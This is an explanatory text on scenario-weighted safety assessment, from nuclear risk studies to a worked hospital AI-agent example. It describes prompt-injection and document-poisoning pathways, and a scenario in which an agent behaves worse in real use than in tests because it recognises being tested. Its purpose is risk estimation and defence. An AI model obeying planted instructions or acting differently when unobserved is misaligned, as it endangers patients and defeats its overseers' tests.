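# Scenario-based safety assessment with likelihood weights and a catch-all scenario

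## What the method calculates and where it comes from

Scenario-based safety assessment is a way to judge whether a system is safe when nobody knows which future it will face. The assessors describe several possible futures, add a catch-all for any they haven't described, and give each a probability. They then judge how safe the system would be in each future, assuming that future occurs, and combine these judgments. Engineers and risk analysts worked out the main parts for nuclear reactors in the 1970s and early 1980s, and AI developers and their reviewers now use versions of it for AI models.

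Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to put an AI agent in charge of its software for a year. The agent would install updates, restart servers, grant and withdraw staff access, and repair faults in the systems that hold prescriptions and test results. The managers ask two colleagues whether this is safe. The head of IT says yes, having watched the agent do three months of routine work without a serious mistake. The security officer says no, because the agent reads incoming support messages and an outsider could plant instructions in one of them.

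The head of IT and the security officer may not disagree about the agent. The head of IT is picturing a quiet year and the security officer is picturing an attack, and they could agree completely on how the agent would behave in each. A bare "safe" or "unsafe" leaves out which future the speaker had in mind and how likely the speaker thinks it is, so the managers have nothing to check. Probably neither answer covers the case where the supplier replaces the underlying model in June.

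### Three questions and one formula

The usual starting point is a paper by two American risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is then the whole set of triplets:

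R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan (1997) fills in one line as an example in *The Words of Risk Analysis*. The scenario is a fire or explosion, its likelihood is 0.01 per cent, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental problems and some harm to reputation.

A scenario here is a described class of possible futures, not one exact course of events. Kaplan and Garrick's example is "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. In the hospital, "an outsider gets instructions to the agent" covers an attack in March or October, whether it exposes a staff rota or shuts down the pharmacy system.

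Kaplan and Garrick add in a footnote that the classes must not overlap, or the same event will appear twice. If the classes also cover every possible future, they form a partition, meaning that each future falls in exactly one class. A list of accidents alone is not a partition, since most years pass without an accident. Kaplan's later version of the definition therefore includes an "as planned" scenario in which everything goes right, and he advises analysts to write it down first.

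The probability of a scenario is its weight, and the weights across a partition sum to 1. This particular year at the hospital will happen only once, so nobody can find a weight by counting how often the scenario happens. Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a measure of what someone knows, and they set its scale with a lottery in which a blindfolded person draws one coupon from a mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A weight of 0.1 for the attack scenario means the assessor is as confident of an attack as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower.

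That leaves the consequences. A reactor scenario often runs all the way to the damage: the pipe breaks, the pumps fail, the core melts. The hospital scenarios stop earlier, at the conditions in which the agent has to work, and harm may or may not follow. So the third element becomes a conditional risk, meaning the probability (or the expected size) of the harm, given that the scenario occurs. Total risk is the sum over all scenarios of weight times conditional risk. For the probability of a harm:

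P(harm) = Σ P(scenario) × P(harm given scenario)

This is a theorem of probability and holds exactly for any partition. If the result is wrong, either the inputs are wrong or the scenarios overlap or leave gaps. The sum is the core of the calculation, but Kaplan and Garrick would not have stopped there, since they held that risk is a curve rather than a single number.

In the hospital example, the harm is at least one patient being injured because of something the agent did. We assume for now that only two futures are possible, and we use invented figures for both. The quiet year has a weight of 0.9 and a conditional risk of 0.01, and the attack has a weight of 0.1 and a conditional risk of 0.2.

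P(harm) = (0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.009 + 0.020 = 0.029

The total is about 3 per cent, and more than two thirds of it comes from a scenario with a one-in-ten chance. If the security officer accepts both conditional risks but puts the chance of an attack at one half, the total is 10.5 per cent. The managers can see that their colleagues disagree about how likely an attack is, not about the agent, and can ask somebody who knows how often hospitals are attacked.

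### The list that never ends

The calculation above assumed that only two futures were possible, but there are more. The same problem of an incomplete list had already caused a public dispute over nuclear power.

In March 1972, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Rasmussen proposed to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of many chains of component failures. Hanauer found the plan persuasive but wondered whether the agency dared attempt it yet. The study began that summer and took three years and about 70 person-years. The agency's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it.

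The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts from the failure of a system and works back to the broken valves, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it. The team had some data on these causes. Earlier studies were bounding assessments, which deliberately use pessimistic assumptions to obtain an upper limit on harm, but Rasmussen's team wanted a realistic figure. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of an accident killing ten or more people at about one in three million.

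Small probabilities of this kind come from multiplying along a chain. A companion volume, the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), works through a rough case for a small leak of coolant (WASH-1400 was the study's report number):

- the pipe breaks: 1 in 1,000 per year
- a safety system then fails: 1 in 100
- the containment building fails in a particular way: 1 in 10
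- the weather is of the relevant kind: 1 in 10
- the exposed population is of the relevant size: 1 in 100

Multiplying these together gives one in a billion per reactor per year. A result that small depends heavily on the list being complete. If the team had missed another route to the same disaster, with a chance of only one in ten million a year, that route would be a hundred times more likely than the one they calculated.

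Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase the critics' objection as follows. A risk analysis is a list of scenarios, and since the true list is infinite and any actual list is finite, every analysis is incomplete. Critics therefore distrust even a careful analysis, because they worry about the accidents it leaves out.

In their analysis of comments, Rasmussen's team answered with an argument from physics, which is stronger than an appeal to how hard they had looked. Nearly all the radioactivity stays inside the fuel unless the fuel melts. Fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the cooling carries away, and that happens only if the plant loses its coolant or suffers some upset in power or heat removal. Fuel sits in only a few places on the site, and a large release could come from only two of them, the reactor core and the pool for spent fuel. So whatever starts an accident, it can cause a large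 release only in one of a few known ways.

I think this is the right approach where the physics allows it, but it solves less of the problem than it seems to. An unforeseen cause of coolant loss would fall into one of the team's categories, but its probability would still be missing from the total. Something similar happened during the study. The August 1974 draft had considered large electrical fires without quantifying them. In March 1975 such a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team added the sequence to the final report and found that it made no significant difference to the results. In the study's summary, the team acknowledged that nobody could prove the list complete, and said only that it was unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would change the overall risk much.

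The NRC later appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) agreed with the critics that completeness in the mathematical sense is "conceptually impossible". They wrote that analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. They counted a contribution as significant if it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. By that standard, no important new sequence had turned up since the study's publication, though some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would. Some concluded that unidentified sequences might multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, not by ten. Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could provide that much confidence for such a complex machine.

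The panel was in effect arguing about the size of a catch-all scenario, although the table had no line for one. It also found faults in the data and the statistics, and in January 1979 the NRC announced that it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later, and *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, credits the accident with reviving the method.

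### The "other" category

Kaplan and Garrick accepted that the critics had found a weakness in the formalism, and they fixed it by adding another category to the list of scenarios, which were already categories. This category, N + 1, is called "other" and by definition contains every scenario not elsewhere on the list. It is the catch-all scenario, and the scenarios that the assessors have described are the named scenarios.

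They admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but argued that it replaces the unanswerable question "What about the things you have not thought of?" with "What probability should we assign to the residual category?", which can be addressed with evidence, as for any other line in the table. They noted that one piece of evidence is always available, which is that no such scenario has happened yet (otherwise it would be on the list). They proposed using it to estimate the probability with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

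Here is the hospital again with the extra line. The figures are still invented.

| Scenario | Weight | Conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.0085 |
| Attack through messages | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| Catch-all | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0435 |

An assessor who leaves out the catch-all scenario to avoid guessing at it is still making a guess. If the assessor keeps the named scenarios' weights and drops the remaining 0.05, the total falls to 0.0285, which treats every undescribed future as harmless. If the assessor scales the two named weights up until they sum to 1, the total is 0.030, which assumes that undescribed futures are exactly as dangerous as the described ones are on average. Either assumption could be defended, but the assessor should have to justify the choice.

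The catch-all scenario makes the list logically complete but adds no knowledge about the missing accidents. It also needs estimates of both likelihood and damage. Kaplan and Garrick use Bayes' theorem to estimate how often an unlisted scenario might occur, but they offer no comparable method for estimating how much damage it would do.

### Whether every alternative has the same gap

Before introducing the "other" category in their paper, Kaplan and Garrick gave the critics another reply. They argued that an incomplete analysis of reactors is not by itself a reason to reject them, because the alternatives also carry risks, and any analysis of those risks will be incomplete in the same way. The Lewis panel had made a related recommendation, that the government assess the risks of other ways of generating electricity.

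The reply works against a critic who says that the list is incomplete and the work should therefore stop. Hansson (2004) turns a similar idea into a test in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on the nanotechnology debate. Almost any action might set off social conflicts that end in a war. If a disaster is just as plausible without the action as with it, its mere possibility is no reason against acting.

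But some possibilities pass the test. Hansson describes signs of a serious case: the technology is new, its effects have no natural limit in space or time, or it interferes with a complex system in balance. A catch-all scenario can therefore count more against one option than another. Kaplan and Garrick's treatment of the evidence supports the same conclusion. If years without a surprise are evidence that surprises are rare, there is a great deal of that evidence for an old technology and almost none for a new one.

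Suppose the hospital's alternative is to leave its own IT staff in charge, as it has for twenty years. Staff make mistakes, so their named scenarios contribute 0.035, against 0.0285 for the agent, which makes the agent safer on the named scenarios alone. The managers then give the staff option a catch-all with a weight of 0.01 and a conditional risk of 0.1, which adds 0.001. The total is now 0.036 for the staff and 0.0435 for the agent, so the staff option is safer. Both lists were incomplete, as Kaplan and Garrick said they would be, but the order reversed because the agent's catch-all adds 0.015, much more than the staff's. Kaplan and Garrick's reply is a good reason not to reject a technology merely because its list is incomplete, but it doesn't justify leaving out the catch-all when comparing two options.

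### The steps in order

1. Frame the question: which system, over what period, which harm, and compared with what alternative.
2. Divide the future into named scenarios and add the catch-all, so that together they form a partition.
3. Give each named scenario a weight, from data where they exist and otherwise through elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from experts.
4. Give the catch-all scenario its weight, and check that all the weights sum to 1.
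5. Judge the conditional risk inside each scenario as if that scenario had occurred.
6. Combine the results into a total risk and compare it with the risk limit, the level above which the decision-maker will not proceed. A decision-maker may also set a limit for the risk within a single scenario.

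## Framing the question and dividing the future into scenarios

The hospital's total of 0.0435 is the estimated probability that something the agent does will injure at least one patient within a year. The assessors write down the exact question first because, if two of them have slightly different questions in mind, their numbers won't be comparable, however carefully they handle the scenarios.

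### What to fix before listing anything

Suppose the head of IT counts only injuries as harm, while the security officer also counts a prescription that arrives a day late. Late prescriptions are common, so the security officer's conditional risks might be 0.5 in a quiet year and 0.9 in the other two scenarios. With the same weights as before, the security officer's total risk is 0.56. This is thirteen times the head of IT's figure, even though the two agree about everything that could happen.

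AI policy has the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points to the phrase "meaningful uplift", which AI developers use for the help a model might give somebody making a biological weapon. The concern is real, but the phrase gives no way to tell when a model's help has become meaningful. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Assessors who disagree about whether such an event will happen could still agree afterwards on whether it had.

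The period matters just as much. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (US National Academies, 2023) keeps Kaplan and Garrick's three questions and adds the time horizon as a fourth. If every year at the hospital were alike and independent of the others, a risk of 4.35 per cent over one year would become 20 per cent over five. But the years won't be alike, and a five-year assessment would need scenarios that hardly matter over one year, such as a change of supplier. Mismatched units can also cause errors. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts to one per 114,155 aircraft years. Comparing a yearly figure with the hourly limit without converting it gives an error of a factor of 8,760.

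The system being assessed includes its safeguards. Jackson and colleagues assess AI systems rather than models alone, because tools and interfaces affect what a model can do. At the hospital, the system is the agent, a filter on incoming messages, and a rule that a member of staff approves any change to the pharmacy software. If busy staff abandon the approval rule in March, the figure no longer applies to the system in use. The assessment should therefore either be limited to the time the rule is in force or include scenarios in which staff abandon it, weighted by how likely that is.

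How complete the list of scenarios must be depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that an underestimate of risk may still help someone choose between safeguards, but that enforcing a risk limit may require an upper bound. A list of five attacks could be enough for the hospital to choose which filter to buy, but not to decide whether to use the agent at all.

The last thing to specify is the alternative to using the AI. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, first estimate a baseline, the risk of cyberattacks without AI, and then how much AI adds. The hospital's own staff carried a total risk of 0.036, so the agent adds 0.0075. If the managers have a risk limit of 0.01, the agent exceeds it on total risk but not on added risk, so they should say which one the limit applies to before they see the figures. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control over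 an AI has no such baseline. Jackson and colleagues say that even for cyberattacks the baseline is getting harder to find, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that leave no obvious trace.

### Finding the scenarios

The hospital's assessors can use the same two diagrams as Rasmussen's team. An event tree works forward, here from a message with hidden instructions to change a table of drug doses. With invented figures, the tree has four paths:

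| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the message | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| The filter misses it and the agent ignores it | 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| The agent obeys and a member of staff refuses the change | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.004 |
| The agent obeys and a member of staff approves the change | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.001 |

Each branch of an event tree is a yes or a no, so the paths can't overlap and their probabilities sum to 1. The tree therefore partitions the possible futures, but only those that begin with its initiating event. Each later probability is conditional on the earlier outcomes. The 0.05 is the chance that the agent obeys a message that has already got past the filter, and such messages are probably better crafted than average. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence between their parameters, which the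 evidence rarely justifies.

A fault tree works backward from a harm, here a patient receiving the wrong dose. For that to happen, the screen must show a wrong dose and the pharmacist must fail to notice it, so analysts join these two events with an AND gate. The wrong dose on the screen could come from a planted instruction, a faulty update or an old backup that the agent restored by mistake, so they join these three causes with an OR gate. From the finished tree they read off the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm. This tree has three, and all of them include the pharmacist's lapse, so the pharmacist's check is an obvious safeguard to strengthen.

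Working backward turned up the old backup, which nobody would have found by thinking about attackers. But a fault tree does not produce a partition, because an OR gate allows several causes at once. A faulty update and a planted instruction, for example, can both occur in the same year. Experiments have also found that people tend to overlook missing branches. Those results bear on the weight of the catch-all scenario and are discussed with it.

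Both kinds of tree need a starting point, which a checklist can supply. Engineers planning to bury nuclear waste may have to look up to a million years ahead. They begin with a list of features, events and processes, such as the composition of the groundwater, an earthquake or the slow corrosion of a canister. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Features, Events and Processes (IFEP) List* (2024) is a generic version for any deep repository and builds on work the intergovernmental agency began in the early 1990s.

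In *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) describe how analysts then screen the list, map which factors influence which, and generate scenarios by varying the factors. The analysts need to vary only factors whose course is uncertain and that no model predicts from the others. For example, if the load on a canister determines how much of its copper wall survives, the scenarios have to cover different loads, but the copper's thickness can be calculated from the load.

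A checklist reminds people of what others have thought of. Tosoni and colleagues doubt that any method can guarantee that a checklist includes every important factor, because experts look for the factors they know and workshops tend to favour consensus over diversity. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) point out in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods can give different sets of scenarios for the same problem, which is a good reason to use two methods and compare the results. If the fault tree finds three causes that the event trees missed, there are probably others that both missed.

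### A few illustrative scenarios or thousands of sampled ones

Tosoni and colleagues reviewed 14 repository assessments and found two approaches. Ten of the assessments used what the reviewers call the pluralistic approach, in which experts postulate a fairly small number of scenarios. In one scenario for the Finnish repository at Olkiluoto, a hole grows in a canister near a fracture that conducts water, a path out of the canister opens after 1,000 years, the buffer around the canister is eroded, and the groundwater is brackish. The repository passes if the radiological consequences stay below the regulatory limit in every scenario.

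The other four assessments were probabilistic. Analysts assigned probability distributions to the uncertain factors and had a computer sample many possible futures, often thousands. Under this approach, the repository passes if the expected consequences stay below the limit and the probability of exceeding it is acceptably low.

Readers can follow and dispute an illustrative scenario more easily than thousands of sampled curves. But the case for completeness rests on the experts' claim that their scenarios are representative, and passing all of them does not show how much of the future lies outside them. The Finnish regulator remarked that the approach at Olkiluoto might not be fully comprehensive. Sampling covers combinations of factors better, since analysts with enough computer time can keep drawing futures until the estimate settles, but it also leaves out any factor that nobody listed.

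Tosoni and colleagues propose a more practical standard, which is to cover every scenario in which some part of the system misses its safety target. In their example, a simulation starts with the heaviest load on a canister, 60 megapascals, and works down. At 40 megapascals some copper survives, and since a lighter load can't do more damage, the analysts can skip the lighter loads. This shortcut works only if more of something is always worse. That may be true of the number of hostile messages reaching the hospital, but not of software updates, which both remove faults and introduce them.

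A weighted assessment takes something from each approach. It has few enough scenarios for people to discuss, but each must be a class of futures with a probability, as in the sampled assessments. The chance of exactly the sequence in the Olkiluoto scenario is practically zero, so the scenario would have to be widened to a class such as "a canister leaks early" before it could be given a weight.

### How AI researchers build scenarios

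*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), another paper from SaferAI, defines a scenario as a chain from one hazard to one harm. A well-formed scenario includes the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a barrier may work or fail, and the final harm. At the hospital, the hazard is a message with hidden instructions, and the agent must already have permission to edit dose tables. The filter misses the message, the agent follows the instructions, the approval step fails and a patient receives an overdose. A scenario described only as "misuse of the agent" would omit almost all of these details.

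The same paper surveys nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. Touzet and colleagues conclude that all five industries combine probabilistic analysis with deterministic tests, in which engineers choose a severe event and show that the system survives it, however unlikely the event is. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Banks estimate the probability of losses and also undergo stress tests against a fixed recession scenario. Submarines fit the conclusion least well. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme excludes probabilistic assessments from certification because nobody can verify them, and engineers use them only for some new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

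The survey suggests that a scenario can serve both as a term in the weighted sum and as a test that the system must pass regardless of the scenario's weight. Touzet and colleagues want both for AI, but they concede that the second use, deterministic testing, is difficult at present. Engineers can calculate from physical laws whether a hull will hold at a given depth, but developers have no comparable theory of what a large AI model will do. A model that passes a test may therefore still fail on a slightly different input.

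Listing chains soon produces too many to assess. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method and got 560 combinations. They kept those with a record of past attacks, added a few novel ones and removed implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites. They also favoured scenarios where AI would make a difference by improving attackers' skills, increasing the number of attacks or making new kinds possible.

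This is a sensible way to decide what to study, but it does not show how much risk lies in the combinations they dropped. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, find no objective criteria for judging whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, and suggest that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) choose breadth over depth. Their taxonomy has four top-level categories, which are capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system's tools and surroundings allow) and impact domains (where harm would occur). Each category divides through five levels down to individual hazards. Assessors take one aspect at a time, hold the others fixed and ask what harm would become possible if this aspect reached its highest plausible level. They look for harm from competence as well as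 error, since an agent that is very good at finding passwords can be dangerous without making a mistake. They also examine pairs of aspects, such as knowledge of security flaws combined with privileged access.

For each hazard, the assessors trace a risk pathway, forward from the system or backward from the harm. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that looks up information in a store of documents:

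- source aspect: the system can add outside documents to its store
- first hazard: an attacker supplies a document with hidden instructions
- intermediate step: the system processes the document and stores it
- propagation: the system retrieves the document during routine work
- final hazard: the system forwards sensitive data to an outsider
- impact domain: individuals' privacy and security

The categories overlap on purpose, because Wisakanto and colleagues would rather find a hazard twice than miss it. This makes the taxonomy good for finding hazards, but its entries are not mutually exclusive. Two pathways may describe the same event in different ways, or both may occur in the same year, so assessors who want to add up the risks first have to sort the pathways into scenarios that don't overlap. The same is true of the pathways in the risk report by the AI developer Anthropic, which are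 part of current practice.

### Giving every future one place

In a partition every future has exactly one place, if only in the catch-all scenario. A good partition also passes these tests:

- At the end of the period, an observer could tell which scenario had occurred.
- The scenarios differ in how safe the system would be.
- Each scenario describes conditions and leaves out the harm. "The agent injures a patient" has a conditional risk of 1, which moves the whole problem into its weight.

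Assessors can sometimes live with overlap. The analysts of Yucca Mountain, the proposed US repository in Nevada, considered six kinds of disruptive event, including early failure of a waste package, intruding magma and earthquakes. Several of these can happen to the same repository. Without its terms for time and for uncertainty about the models, the calculation that Tosoni and colleagues report is:

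expected dose ≈ dose in the nominal scenario + Σ P(event occurs at least once) × average extra dose if it does

This works if an earthquake adds the same dose whether or not magma has intruded, and the analysts adopted assumptions that kept the effects separate. A full partition would have needed 64 (2⁶) scenarios.

However, the analysts defined the nominal scenario as the absence of all six kinds of event, which leaves nothing for a catch-all scenario. A disturbance that nobody thought of involves none of the six, so it counts as nominal and is assigned the dose of an undisturbed repository. The hospital can avoid this by listing what must be true of a quiet year: the same model, the same permissions, the usual kinds of message and working safeguards. A year with an important surprise then fits none of the described scenarios and goes to the catch-all.

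Suppose the supplier tells the hospital's managers that it may replace the underlying model during the year. They add a scenario for this with a weight of 0.20 and a conditional risk of 0.03, and lower the weight of the quiet year to 0.65. The attack stays at 0.10 and the catch-all at 0.05, so the weights sum to 1. The total risk is 0.0475.

The two scenarios in the table overlap, because an attack and a replacement can happen in the same year. The managers had judged the attack scenario assuming the familiar model was still in use, and the replacement scenario assuming no attack. They therefore split the two scenarios into three: attack only, replacement only, and both. They set the probability of both at 0.04, twice what it would be if the two events were independent, because attackers like to try new software. The new model has not been tested against planted instructions, so they set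 the conditional risk for "both" at 0.5.

| Scenario | Weight | Conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.0069 |
| Attack only | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.0120 |
| Replacement only | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.0048 |
| Attack and replacement | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.0200 |
| Catch-all | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0587 |

Here the overlap made the total too low, not too high as double counting would, because nobody had judged the combination. The weights summed to 1 both times, so checking the sum did not reveal the problem. A more reliable check is to ask, for each pair of scenarios, whether one year could belong to both.

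### How many scenarios to keep

Scenarios can always be split further, but ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024 scenarios, far more than anybody can judge carefully. Murray and colleagues say that more detail makes each part easier to estimate and shows which parts matter most. But an expert who estimates whether a hospital's defences will fail takes many routes of attack into account without naming them, while a detailed model includes only the routes that somebody wrote down. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the separate parts, so the combined estimate matches no real attack. Murray and colleagues' rule is to stop splitting when the choice of parts would introduce more error than it removes.

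The safest way to shorten a list of scenarios is to merge those with similar conditional risks. Merging leaves the total risk unchanged as long as the merged scenario's conditional risk is the average of the old ones, weighted by their likelihoods.

Dropping scenarios takes more care. In the repaired table, the combination of attack and replacement has the smallest weight but contributes the most to total risk. Removing every scenario with a weight below 0.05 would omit a third of the risk from the total. A cut-off should therefore apply to weight times conditional risk, which requires at least a rough estimate of each scenario's conditional risk before discarding it.

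Tosoni and colleagues also warn that dividing a scenario too finely can remove it from the assessment. The repository literature links this problem to the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose, yet one of them wins. Suppose the hospital drops any scenario with a weight below 0.01, and its scenario for hardware failure has a weight of 0.04. If somebody divides that scenario into eight kinds of failure with weights of 0.005 each, all eight are dropped, even though hardware failure is as likely as before.

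Assessors can prevent this by screening before they split, and by grouping whatever they screen out into one scenario called "minor disturbances", with the combined weight and a pessimistic conditional risk. These futures don't belong in the catch-all scenario, because somebody has described them. The limit should also apply to the combined contribution of the scenarios screened out. Thirty scenarios that each contribute just under 0.0005 add up to almost 0.015, a quarter of the hospital's total.

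### Signs that the list has gone wrong

One vivid example can distort the risk estimate for a whole class of scenarios. The hospital's attack scenario includes minor leaks as well as a shutdown of the pharmacy system, but people tend to picture the shutdown. If they apply the shutdown's conditional risk of, say, 0.9 to the whole class, a weight of 0.10 contributes 0.09 to the overall risk instead of 0.02. The opposite mistake is to estimate the weight of the shutdown alone, which leaves the milder attacks out of the table. It helps to write down three quite different members of each class and judge the safety of each.

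Some lists contain scenarios that are described differently but have the same safety implications. For example, an attack by criminals and an attack by a foreign state may use the same messages, meet the same safeguards and do the same damage. Listing them separately then makes the list look more thorough without adding information. The one good reason to separate them is that the evidence about their likelihood comes from different sources, such as police records and intelligence reports.

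The hardest fault to see is a list that contains only what the available tests can measure, because every line in it has good evidence behind it. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk depend more on which measurements exist than on which causal chains matter most, and Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar complaint about assessments that stick to specific, measurable risks. Assessors can look for this fault by noting beside each scenario which test or record informs it. If every scenario has one, the list was probably drawn up from the tests. The hospital's supplier may well have test results for routine work and for planted instructions, but it can't have any for a model it hasn't built yet, so a list based on its test results would omit the combination that contributes most to the total.

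## Assigning likelihoods to the named scenarios

So far the hospital's weights have been guesses. To defend the 0.10 for an attack, the managers need evidence, and some kinds are much stronger than others. The strongest is a count of how often the event has happened under the same conditions. Counts from similar systems come next, followed by a probability calculated from the steps that lead to the event. Expert judgement is the weakest, and AI assessments rely heavily on it.

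### Where a weight can come from

Counting works for frequent events in stable conditions. A ten-year log of the hospital's server failures, for instance, would give a good estimate for next year. Counting is much less useful for rare events. The head of IT's three clean months prove little, because an agent that made a serious mistake on 3.3 per cent of days, about twelve days a year, would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting through 90 days without one.

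Records also have gaps. Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' review worried that developers publicise successes and leave out failures, and that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did. Incident reports often omit which AI tools or capabilities played a part. The usual lists of software vulnerabilities don't record AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it.

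If the hospital has no record of its own, it can look at other hospitals, but it has to decide which ones are similar. Suppose attackers hit 12 of 150 hospitals of its size last year (8 per cent), including two of the ten that let an AI agent read incoming messages (20 per cent). The smaller group is a better match, but one attack fewer would have halved its rate. The assessors should report both rates and explain their choice of a likelihood weight between the two.

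Crude comparisons like this are hard to beat. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on earlier forecasting questions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on the 38 questions that now have answers, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. This makes them less suited to a safety assessment, which is mostly about the year when something does happen.

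A chain of conditional probabilities suits an event that has never happened but whose steps have, such as the accidents in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Assessors may wrongly treat the steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues note that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that helps with writing malware probably also helps with evading detection.

Links between parameters can greatly change a scenario's likelihood. Suppose an attack on the hospital needs three steps, each with a 0.1 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.001. But if there is a 0.05 chance that the attackers have a very capable AI model, each step might have a 0.9 chance of success with the model and about 0.058 without it. Each step's average chance is still 0.1, but the chance that all three succeed is 0.037, which is 37 times higher. Modelling such links takes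 more estimates, since five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to use few parameters.

When no count, comparison or chain is available, assessors can still use expert judgement, though experts also struggle when they have no data to start from. Few people know both AI and the field where the harm would occur. Jackson and colleagues think expert estimates are increasingly used partly to make up for tests that don't measure what a risk model needs, and they want better tests as well as better ways of questioning experts.

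### How far a test should move a weight

A test result can change a scenario's weight, though it isn't itself a weight. Suppose the managers add a scenario in which the agent behaves worse at work than its tests suggest, perhaps because it can recognise a test. They give this scenario a weight of 5 per cent and assume the agent is sound in all the others. The supplier then runs a new test, and the agent passes.

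Bayes' theorem gives the new weight:

P(bad given pass) = P(bad) × P(pass given bad) / [P(bad) × P(pass given bad) + P(sound) × P(pass given sound)]

If a bad model would pass 90 per cent of the time and a sound one 95 per cent, a pass lowers the probability that the model is bad only slightly, from 5 per cent to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.9025), or about 4.7 per cent. If a bad model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.9025), or about 0.6 per cent. The weights of the other scenarios rise in proportion to their size, so the total stays at 1.

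| Chance that a bad model passes | Chance that a sound model passes | Weight after a pass | Weight after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.6% | 49% |

When a model passes a test, the weight of the bad scenario falls only to the extent that a bad model was more likely than a sound one to fail. Working out how far it falls requires the pass rates of both sound and bad models, and the rate for sound models is easier to get.

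Ten passes on the weaker test would lower the weight to 3.0 per cent if the results were independent. But a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the other nine, in which case the later passes add almost nothing.

The hardest input to estimate is how often a bad model would pass the test. The supplier could train some models with known faults and count how many the test catches, although faults planted deliberately may be easier to find than ones that arose by accident. If the supplier can't estimate this rate, the managers should try both 0.9 and 0.1 in the formula before they are reassured by a pass.

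The same reasoning can help assessors choose what to investigate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to build small networks of forecasting questions about AI risk, looking for questions whose answers would be especially informative. At the hospital, asking whether the agent followed any planted instruction when it had no sign that it was being tested would be much more informative than asking whether it passed its routine tests.

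Weights also go out of date. The workshop experts didn't agree on how often to revise a risk model, but most thought that changes in the evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision. Revising only on a fixed schedule would be too slow in some years and waste effort in others.

### Getting probabilities from experts

Suppose the managers ask five people for the probability of an attack in the coming year. Each person works alone to write down an estimate, a range and their reasons, because once the security officer has said "50 per cent" aloud, the others will move towards it. They then compare and discuss their answers, preferably with an outsider chairing. They may find that one of them counted blocked attempts as attacks, or that another knows of a recent break-in at the hospital's supplier. Afterwards each person estimates again, alone,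 and they don't have to agree.

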